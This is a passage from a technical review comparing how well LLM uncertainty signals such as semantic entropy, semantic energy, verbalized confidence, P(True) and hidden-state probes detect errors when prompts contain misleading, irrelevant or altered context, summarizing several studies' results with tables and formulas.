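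Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples have the same meaning, so it can't rank those answers. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank them using raw logits. Converting logits into probabilities keeps only the differences between them and discards their overall level. Ma and colleagues argue that this level can indicate how well training has prepared the model for a question, so a model might give the same answer every time but with lower logits when the question is unfamiliar.

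Their method samples several responses and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. When all n responses fall into one group, the score is

E = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

Here zᵢₜ is the logit of the token chosen at position t in response i, and Tᵢ is the length of that response. Higher logits give lower energy, which the method treats as lower uncertainty.

In tests of Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.748 and 0.810 over all questions, compared with 0.696 to 0.774 for semantic entropy. The questions came from TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The table covers only the questions where all the samples agreed, on which semantic entropy's AUROC is 0.5 by definition. The last column shows what percentage of wrong answers semantic energy would flag at a threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones, compared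 with 5% for guessing.

| Model | Dataset | Share of agreed answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic energy | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 13% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 | 12% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 17% |

Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions where its answers agreed completely, even though these questions had no distractors. Semantic energy recovers some of the missing information, but at this threshold it still misses at least 80% of the wrong answers.

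The comparison also doesn't show whether the logits are responsible for the improvement. Ma and colleagues used only semantic entropy as a baseline. Ordinary token probabilities also vary between questions on which all the samples agree, so an average log probability might have done as well. They acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, because the standard training objective doesn't fix their overall level. They also acknowledge that any link with reliability comes indirectly from how developers initialize and regularize the model.

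A misleading passage could make semantic energy rate a wrong answer as more reliable than a correct one. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's top logit was higher when it began to copy "Oliver Trump" from the false statement than when it answered "Joe Biden" from memory. On those first tokens, semantic energy would favor the copied answer. One pair of tokens is weak evidence, but the uncertainty score that fell on many of the flipped questions also treats high logits as evidence for an answer. Logits may be high because the model knows the answer or because the answer appears in the prompt, and semantic energy cannot distinguish these cases.

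## Does a model state lower confidence when the context misleads it?

Verbalized confidence could in principle reflect problems in the context that agreement and token probabilities miss. For example, a model given two contradictory passages might return the same answer every time but state only 40% confidence because of the contradiction. In the published tests, models rarely lower their confidence this way.

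### Confidence with retrieved documents

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to read three Wikipedia passages, answer a question, and state a confidence between 0% and 100%. Two were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two were reasoning models of similar size, built on Llama and Qwen and trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, Bamboogle (questions that take two steps to answer) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions).

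The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns give the results when the model was prompted to reason first.

| Model | No documents | BM25 | Contriever | BM25, reasoning first | Contriever, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.409 | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
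| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.552 | 0.583 |

Every average calibration error was above 0.4, so stated confidence and accuracy typically differed by more than 40 percentage points. The error varied widely between datasets. With the reasoning prompt, it was between 0.17 and 0.27 on StrategyQA but between 0.57 and 0.76 on Bamboogle. Stated confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.68.

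All four models were even more poorly calibrated without documents, so these figures don't show that documents make stated confidence worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that documents activate related knowledge in a model and help it detect the limits of that knowledge. A simpler possibility is that documents raise accuracy, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if stated confidence stayed the same.

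### Adding passages to a correct one

To isolate the effect of bad passages, Liu and colleagues compared a prompt containing one correct passage with prompts that also contained two passages written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. The added passages were irrelevant (on another topic), related (on the same topic but without the answer) or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). Here, the first two kinds count as irrelevant context and the third as misleading context.

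The main results cover Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek-trained reasoning counterpart on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. Adding irrelevant or related passages that contained no evidence raised the average stated confidence of both models. It also lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Irrelevant passages lowered it by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the reasoning model, and related passages lowered it by 4.6% and 10.7%.

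Adding contradictory passages raised the calibration error by 31.6% and 35.1%, while average stated confidence stayed about the same. These figures must be percentage points, because the error rose from about 0.1 with the correct passage alone to over 0.4. For an overconfident model, the calibration error is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen by about as much as the error rose.

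A second test used all four datasets and put the correct passage first, second or third. The table averages the results over the three positions.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Reasoning model, ECE | Reasoning model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Correct and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Correct and two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
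| Correct and two contradictory | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

With contradictory passages, confidence ranked answers no better than chance. Llama's error fell from 0.525 when the correct passage came first to 0.445 when it came last, but even the lower figure was almost five times its error with the correct passage alone.

The worst results came from StrategyQA, where Llama's error rose from 0.046 to between 0.49 and 0.65, depending on the correct passage's position. When the correct passage came first, AUROC was 0.29, so wrong answers usually got higher confidence than right ones. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so the two false passages must support the same wrong answer and outnumber the correct passage. On the other datasets, they could support different wrong answers. Models may therefore be most confident in an error when several false passages agree, although StrategyQA's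 questions also differ from the others in other ways.

Llama did worse still when the prompt contained contradictory passages that supported a wrong answer and no correct passage. Its calibration error averaged 0.777. Its AUROC averaged 0.416, which means it tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, which is likely with an error this large, its average confidence was at least 78% and its accuracy at most 22%. When the prompt contained only irrelevant passages, which offered no answer, Llama's confidence was fairly informative, with a calibration error of 0.273 and an AUROC of 0.738.

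One published response shows that a model can mention conflicting information and still state fairly high confidence. The question was which planet Maggie Simpson's alien father comes from. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and the two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama chose Omicron Persei 8 and stated 80% confidence, which it described as "a moderate confidence level due to the conflicting information".

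On test prompts that mixed the different kinds of passage, stated confidence did better than agreement between samples on StrategyQA, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69 against 0.50 to 0.55. But agreement had the higher average AUROC for three of the four models (0.660 against 0.605 for Llama, for example). Its low scores on StrategyQA are what one would expect if distracted samples all move to the only wrong answer available. Some of stated confidence's advantage there may come from separating easy sets of passages from hard ones, since it did badly on StrategyQA when all the prompts had contradictory passages.

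Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples taught the models to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict or don't help. This lowered the average calibration error on these mixed prompts by 9 to 15 points, though Llama's accuracy fell by about 5%. On the question about Maggie's father, the fine-tuned Llama reduced its confidence to 10%, but its new answer, "Xenon Prime", was also wrong and appeared in none of the passages.

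### Why confidence may stay high

One possible explanation comes from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces stated confidence to particular internal components. It reports that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to but are largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. If that holds more generally, a false passage that changes the answer would not in itself lower the stated confidence, because the model would rate the new answer much as it would have rated the old one.

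Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose a different cause, which they call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a topic, merely seeing a claim in the prompt may make it seem likely. A model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the 120% total is a sign that neither number is reliable.

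In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers to each question and rated each answer in a separate prompt. The sum of the ratings tended to be higher on questions the model had answered incorrectly. However, the sum was close to zero on many of those questions and above 1 on many that the model had answered correctly.

Their method, DINCO, uses this total to correct the model's confidence. The "distractors" in the paper's title are rival answers that the model itself generates, not text added to the question. If V(c) is the model's confidence in answer c, and c₀ is the answer it actually gave, the corrected confidence is

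V(c₀) / β, where β = max(1, V(c₀) + Σ V(c) · u(c) · d(c))

The sum runs over the rival answers. The two weights come from a small language model that checks entailment. The weight u is low for a rival that repeats another rival, and d is low for a rival that doesn't contradict the original answer. Taking the maximum with 1 ensures that the correction never raises confidence.

One of the published examples asks what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00, then rated nine alternatives:

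| Rival answer | Confidence | u | d | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
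| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two answers about jars of pickles count as roughly one, and "a secret weapon" adds little to the total because it is compatible with a gun. With the original answer included, the total is about 5.9, so the corrected confidence is 1.00 / 5.9, or 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun", and Wang and Stengel-Eskin say that whether "a gun" should be graded as correct is open to interpretation. Even if "a gun" counts as correct, a model that is equally sure about a bomb and a stash of drugs has little basis for certainty.

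The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that match. Most experiments used P(True) as the confidence score, but the researchers repeated the trivia test with stated percentages. The table gives each model's calibration error, followed by its AUROC.

| Model | Stated confidence | After correction | Sampling agreement | Correction and agreement combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
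| Qwen3-8B | 0.310, 0.791 | 0.232, 0.870 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.117, 0.857 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364, 0.697 | 0.069, 0.812 | 0.233, 0.780 | 0.170, 0.825 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.226, 0.773 | 0.183, 0.825 | 0.065, 0.808 | 0.037, 0.857 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.311, 0.731 | 0.267, 0.787 | 0.303, 0.713 | 0.101, 0.791 |

The correction improved both measures for all four models. In a separate test with P(True) on Qwen3-8B, the combined method did better with ten model calls than agreement did with 100 samples, so comparing rival answers provided information that further sampling did not.

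The results were weaker for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models. The combined method's AUROC was 0.605 when it used only the model's text output (stated percentages and a list of rival answers written on request), compared with 0.750 for agreement alone. With access to token probabilities, the combined method reached 0.786.

Suggestibility implies that a false passage should raise confidence in the answer it states, especially on unfamiliar topics. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin added no misleading passages to their prompts, and their correction may not help when there is one. Suppose a prompt falsely states that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the model rates Sydney at 0.95, Canberra at 0.05 and Melbourne at 0. These ratings add up to 1, so the corrected confidence in Sydney is still 0.95. The method detects when a model finds too many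 answers plausible, but a persuasive false passage may leave only one plausible answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin recognize a similar limit for misconceptions, where they expect the ratings to add up to about the same total for right and wrong answers.

### When the distractors are answer options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that distractors improve calibration. It compares nine models on three sets of factual questions, with and without distractors in the prompt. According to the published abstract, adding the distractors cut calibration error by up to 90% and raised accuracy by up to 460% in relative terms.

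Here, however, a distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice list that also includes the correct answer. Such a list makes the question easier, because the model only has to recognize the answer and can sometimes guess it. Higher accuracy alone reduces an overconfident model's calibration error. If a model always states 90% confidence and is right 10% of the time, its error is 0.80. If the options raise its accuracy to 60%, the error falls to 0.30, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

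A misleading passage usually lowers accuracy, so Chhikara's results can't show whether a model would reduce its confidence after reading one. They suggest that listing alternatives can reduce ordinary overconfidence, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue for rating each alternative in a separate prompt. A model that sees all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its confidence scores add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency their method relies on.

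### Irrelevant text before a math problem

No published study appears to have measured stated confidence on math problems that contain irrelevant sentences, such as those in GSM-IC. The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which put passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of problems.

Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning for problems in MATH-500. The last 64 tokens were removed, and the model rated its confidence in the unfinished solution. It then rated the same reasoning again with different text before the problem. The table shows how often the model gave its highest confidence score. The first column describes the prompt under which the model wrote the reasoning, and the others describe the prompt under which it rated the reasoning.

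| Reasoning written with | Problem alone | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier, unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Shakespeare first | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Earlier problems first | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

The reasoning is identical within each row, so the added text alone must have caused the increase. Adding even 128 tokens, about a paragraph, raised stated confidence by 6 to 9 points. *NOVA* also found that irrelevant passages raised stated confidence.

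The model also did less checking. When the researchers let it continue the unfinished reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became less common. Yet Rodionov and colleagues found only brief mentions of the plays in the reasoning, which the model dismissed as irrelevant. As with the conflict over Maggie's father, the context still affected the stated confidence even when the model noted a problem with it.

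Top confidence on 90% of solutions could be closer to the truth than top confidence on 62%, because reasoning models solve most of MATH-500. In the same paper, the much smaller Olmo-3-7B-Think solved 95.2% of the problems alone and 93.2% after the plays. The confidence table doesn't separate right solutions from wrong ones, so it can't establish overconfidence. It does show that stated confidence can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the solution. *CaliDist* (2026) tries to use this instability as a warning signal.

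Unlike the sentences in GSM-IC, a Shakespeare play also gives the model no numbers to misuse. We can't tell from current evidence whether a model that misuses a number would state lower confidence in its answer.

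## Which confidence signal does best when all are tested on the same questions?

The results so far come from different studies, so a gap between two signals may only reflect different questions or models. Signals are easier to compare when a study tests them on the same questions, but their ranking depends on the kind of error. Semantic entropy is among the best signals when a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample, but the worst when the model repeats one wrong answer. Then P(True) does somewhat better, and hidden-state probes do best. Most of this evidence comes from prompts without distractors.

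### Repeated errors and varying errors

Tan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 repeated it, and inconsistent if any sample differed.

Each of the eight combinations of model and question set has one test set for each kind of error. Within a combination, the test sets have the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations.

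| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors is partly a result of the test's design, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for showing no disagreement, which is what semantic entropy measures. If every error has an entropy of zero, no right answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 if some right answers vary between samples. For example, if 92% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.92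 × 0.5, or 0.46.

Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, at 0.52 and 0.54, so a few errors must have had some entropy. This may be because the entropy score used ten samples, while the definition of the error used 15. The selection also favours semantic entropy on inconsistent errors, where at least one of the 15 samples always differed.

Token probability fell almost to chance, which is unsurprising because an answer that comes up 15 times in a row usually has a high probability. P(True) has no such direct link to repetition and remained somewhat informative, averaging 0.72 on the self-consistent errors in TriviaQA and 0.61 on those in SciQ. The prompt for this version of P(True) included only the question and one proposed answer, without the model's other samples.

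The low sampling temperature makes the definition less strict than it sounds. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1 and a single rival has the remaining 0.18. At temperature 0.5, the answer's probability rises to about 0.95, and all 15 samples agree about half the time, compared with about 5% of the time at temperature 1. The samples for some of these self-consistent errors might therefore have disagreed at a higher temperature.

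Real sets of errors contain both kinds. If a share f of the errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two columns:

Semantic entropy: 0.88(1 − f) + 0.46f

P(True): 0.79(1 − f) + 0.66f

On these figures, semantic entropy is a better signal than P(True) until a little under a third of the errors are self-consistent, after which P(True) is better. The figures are averages over four models, so the crossing point would differ from model to model.

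That share probably grows with model size. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. These are totals across all questions, so they don't show whether some errors changed from one kind to the other. Either way, a larger model's remaining errors are harder to find by resampling.

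The study added no distractors and didn't test verbalized confidence. It suggests that misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training may cause repeated errors, but it doesn't settle the question. P(True) might do worse on an error caused by a false passage, because the passage may still be in the prompt when the model judges the answer.

### Reading the answer with a second model

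The probes in the table read the model's activations at the last token of its answer. They did best on both kinds of error, but Tan and colleagues trained them on labelled examples of the same kind of error they were tested on, which gave them an advantage. A developer who wanted such a probe would first have to find enough repeated errors to train it.

To improve on this, the researchers added a second model, called the verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe reads the verifier's activations. The final error score combines the two:

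s = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

s₁ is the score from the original model's probe, s₂ is the score from the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight chosen on validation data. Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on the other question set, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. This method needs only one pass through the verifier and no further sampling.

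The idea came from the observation that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama3.1-70B is five times as large, however, so the overlap may be low partly because it answers more questions correctly.

Much of the gain from adding a verifier seems to come from having a more knowledgeable model check the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised it to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best value of λ was 1, so the original model's probe added nothing.

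A distractor could weaken this method if both models read it. In MisleadQA, a false passage led six different models to the same wrong option about three quarters of the time. Errors copied from a shared passage would probably overlap far more than 9.6%.

### Common misconceptions

On TruthfulQA, P(True) also loses most of its value. *The Confidence Manifold*, which reported the semantic entropy AUROC of 0.58 mentioned earlier, compared several signals on four models:

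| Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The two GPT-2 models are small and date from 2019, so their poor judgment of their own answers is weak evidence about newer models. P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.64 on the other two models. That range is uncertain because a second comparison in the same paper gives Qwen2-7B a P(True) score of 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

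A model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it when sampled and to endorse it when asked whether it is true. On three sets of more ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B's P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as a probe, which is a classifier based on the model's activations. Probes had a large advantage only on the misconceptions.

The probe scores are also not directly comparable with the others. The probes were trained to tell right answers from wrong ones when the models were given ready-made answers from the dataset, whereas semantic entropy was computed from five answers that the model generated itself. Detecting a supplied wrong answer may be easier than detecting one the model generated, and the paper leaves detection on freely generated answers to future work.

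Probes can also depend heavily on their training data. When the researchers trained one on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on three other datasets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models they tried. Tan and colleagues saw a smaller drop in performance when they moved probes between SciQ and TriviaQA, which are more alike. A probe trained on ordinary prompts might therefore transfer badly to prompts with distractors, but neither study tested this.

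### Math problems with typing errors

In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 30% of the words in math problems, so that "divided" might become "diided", and left all the numbers intact. Agreement was the best of the standard signals in this setting. Typing errors are not distractors, since they add no new information, but every sample is generated from a prompt that contains them.

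On GSM8K, these errors lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.7% to 59.1%. The calibration error of its answer's token probability rose from 9.7% to 35.8%. If the model was overconfident in both cases, its average token probability stayed at about 95% (85.7 + 9.7 before, 59.1 + 35.8 after) despite the drop in accuracy.

The main comparison covers four reasoning models on GSM8K, the easier problems of SVAMP, and competition problems from AIME. The sampling methods drew five answers per problem. For verbalized confidence, the researchers asked the model to re-examine its answer and give a number from 0 to 100. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

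| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Token entropy | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| DisCal | 0.83 | 0.07 |

Agreement had the highest AUROC of the five standard signals in nine of the 12 combinations, probably because typing errors make a model's answers vary more. As the share of altered words rose from 10% to 30%, the average entropy of the sampled answers rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on AIME.

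Semantic entropy's low score is puzzling. According to the paper's text, sampling methods, including semantic entropy, generally did better than token-level ones, but semantic entropy has the lowest average AUROC in the paper's results. Five numerical answers can split in only seven ways, from all five agreeing to all five differing. Agreement and entropy rank these splits in the same order, except that agreement scores a 3–2 split the same as a 3–1–1 split, and a 2–2–1 split the same as a 2–1–1–1 split. Their AUROCs should therefore be similar.

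DisCal normally combines entropy, agreement and token probability. Another test in the paper removed token probability, and the remaining score ranked the seven splits in exactly the order that entropy over the final answers does, so its results show what that entropy can achieve. For one model, Skywork-7B, this score reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.90 on AIME, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 for the semantic entropy baseline. The gap may exist because the baseline compared more than the final answers, or because the two tests graded different answers. In any case, the 0.58 average is poor evidence against semantic entropy.

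DisCal itself multiplies the answer's token probability C by a factor between 0 and 1:

Confidence = C · σ(−3.11H + 1.21S + 0.90)

Here H is the entropy of the five answers, S is the share of them that match the most common answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues fitted the three numbers on GSM8K training problems with typos.

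In one example from real users, the question is how much more likely, as a percentage, someone is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. When the question contained four typing errors, three of the sampled answers were 25% and two were 100%. Token probability was 0.9995, and DisCal lowered the confidence to 0.39. But the answers may have differed because the question is ambiguous, not because of the typing errors. The two probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the first event is 25 percentage points more likely in absolute terms and 100% more likely in relative terms.

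DisCal improves confidence estimates when answers vary, but it helps little when the model repeats the same error. When all five answers agree, H is 0 and S is 1, so the factor is always 0.89. A wrong answer with a token probability near 1 then gets a confidence of about 0.89, just as a right one would.

### Replacing the evidence

Replacing the right passage with a wrong one is closer to adding a distractor, though it also removes the information the model needs. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) tested several signals on prompts altered this way. They replaced the passage in CoQA and TriviaQA questions, and the supporting fact in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

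The researchers' own method uses five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. They trained each one with different settings so that the five would disagree when the data didn't settle the answer. The model returns a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives that answer is higher than the highest probability any adapter gives another. For example, if the adapters gave Canberra between 0.55 and 0.80 and Sydney between 0.10 and 0.40, the model would return only Canberra. If one adapter gave Sydney 0.60, it would return both.

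The table gives AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B. "Errors" means separating right answers from wrong ones on intact prompts, and "replaced" means separating altered prompts from intact ones. Semantic entropy used 16 samples and the original entailment test.

| Signal | CoQA, errors | CoQA, replaced | TriviaQA, errors | TriviaQA, replaced | OpenBookQA, errors | OpenBookQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
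| First-token entropy | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.850 | 0.568 | 0.866 | 0.538 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.629 |
| Entropy of the adapters' average | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.683 | 0.944 | 0.766 |
| Lowest adapter probability | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.882 | 0.942 | 0.781 |

Of the two signals from a single model, token entropy was better at detecting errors on all three datasets, while semantic entropy was better at detecting the replaced evidence on two of them. The adapters did better than either in most columns, but they were trained on each dataset's training questions. Their scores were also for different answers from the original model's, so the "errors" columns don't compare exactly the same mistakes.

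The ranking also changed with the model. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy detected replaced passages slightly better than the lowest adapter probability did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the adapters' average probability did better than their lowest, and most single-model signals were barely above chance.

For distractors, the task that matters is separating right from wrong answers when the prompt is already flawed, and neither task quite tests that. Recognizing a flawed prompt can be a poor substitute. On OpenBookQA, replacing the supporting fact lowered the share of questions on which the adapters committed to an answer from 87–92% to 65–71%. The answers they still committed to were 89–96% correct, so many of the altered prompts led to no error.

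Replacing the correct passage with a wrong one usually didn't make the sampled answers differ in meaning. For CoQA and TriviaQA, Manchingal and colleagues tried to set a threshold for each signal so that it would accept as many intact prompts as their own method did. They couldn't do this for semantic entropy because it was zero on most prompts. Even at its strictest setting, it accepted most of the prompts with the wrong passage, which means that all 16 samples had the same meaning on most of those prompts. Some of these repeated answers may have been right, and some may have been statements that the passage didn't contain the answer.

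The adapters can also miss repeated errors. All five share the same underlying model, and the researchers acknowledge that they can all agree on an error that comes from it.

### How should uncertainty respond to a document?

The comparisons above measure how well each signal ranks answers. Soudani and colleagues also propose five rules, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a system adds documents to a question. Each axiom compares the model's uncertainty about the answer it gives without documents to its uncertainty about the answer it gives with them.

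The table shows how often four measures satisfied the first four axioms, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The model was Llama2-chat 7B, and Contriever retrieved the documents.

| What happens when documents are added | Uncertainty should | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer stays the same and the documents support it | Fall | 57% | 66% | 53% | 49% |
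| 2. The answer stays the same but the documents contradict it | Rise | 45% | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| 3. The answer changes from wrong to right | Fall | 78% | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| 4. The answer changes from right to wrong | Rise | 52% | 40% | 28% | 23% |
| 5. The answer stays the same and the documents are unrelated | Stay about the same | | | | |

Ordinary entropy here is the average negative log probability of the sampled answers, without grouping by meaning. The last two columns use only the similarity between sampled answers. Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre.

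All four measures did better on the axioms that require uncertainty to fall than on those that require it to rise. The fourth axiom matters most here because it covers documents that mislead the model. The measures that used only similarity between samples satisfied it least often, while ordinary entropy satisfied it 52% of the time, close to chance. This fits the argument that measuring only agreement loses information that token probabilities partly keep. Ties probably account for some of the gap, though, since uncertainty that stays at its minimum doesn't count as a rise.

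Ordinary entropy did better on the second and fourth axioms, but it was not a better error detector overall. Its AUROC with documents averaged 0.65, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy. MARS, a more elaborate method that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, did not obey those two axioms any better.

Soudani and colleagues tested the fifth axiom separately, by adding deliberately irrelevant documents. For Llama2, only the MARS versions of ordinary and semantic entropy passed the test on some of the datasets. Semantic entropy without MARS rose significantly on all three, even though the answers hadn't changed. For Mistral-7B, every measure passed on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

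The axioms assume that the documents are true and don't contradict one another. A false passage breaks this assumption and can reverse what the axioms require. Suppose a model answers Canberra on its own, then reads that Sydney is Australia's capital and changes its answer to Sydney. The answer has gone from right to wrong, so under the fourth axiom uncertainty should rise. But the passage supports Sydney and contradicts Canberra, so if the change is judged against the passage instead of the correct answer, the third axiom applies and uncertainty should fall.

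This matters because the researchers also use the passage to correct the uncertainty scores. They multiply the uncertainty U by a factor that depends on how well the answers match each other and the document:

Corrected U = (1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05R₁ − 0.90R₂) · U

E is the similarity between the answer given without the document and the answer given with it. R₁ and R₂ measure how well the document supports the first and second answers, respectively. When a fact-checking model supplied R₁ and R₂, this correction raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76.

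In the Sydney example, E and R₁ are near 0 and R₂ is near 1, so the correction cuts the wrong answer's uncertainty by 70%. If the model had ignored the passage and kept answering Canberra, E would be near 1 and the other two near 0, and the correction would raise the right answer's uncertainty by 15%. The correction works for a system whose documents are reliable, but it would make errors copied from a false passage harder to detect.

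### Which comparisons are missing

None of these studies tests all the main signals on questions with a misleading passage. The evidence that P(True) and probes remain somewhat useful for detecting repeated errors comes from prompts with nothing added. The studies that alter the prompt mostly test sampling methods and token probabilities. NOVA compares only verbalized confidence and agreement, and *Lost in the Noise* reports only average token entropy. In the table, a dash marks a signal missing from the comparison.

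| Study | Task | Change to the prompt | Agreement or semantic entropy | Token probability or entropy | P(True) | Verbalized confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Trivia and science questions | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Common misconceptions | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Math | Typing errors | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | — |
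| Manchingal and colleagues | Question answering | Evidence replaced | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| Soudani and colleagues | Question answering | Retrieved or irrelevant documents | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| NOVA | Question answering | Irrelevant, related or contradictory passages | Yes | — | — | Yes | — |
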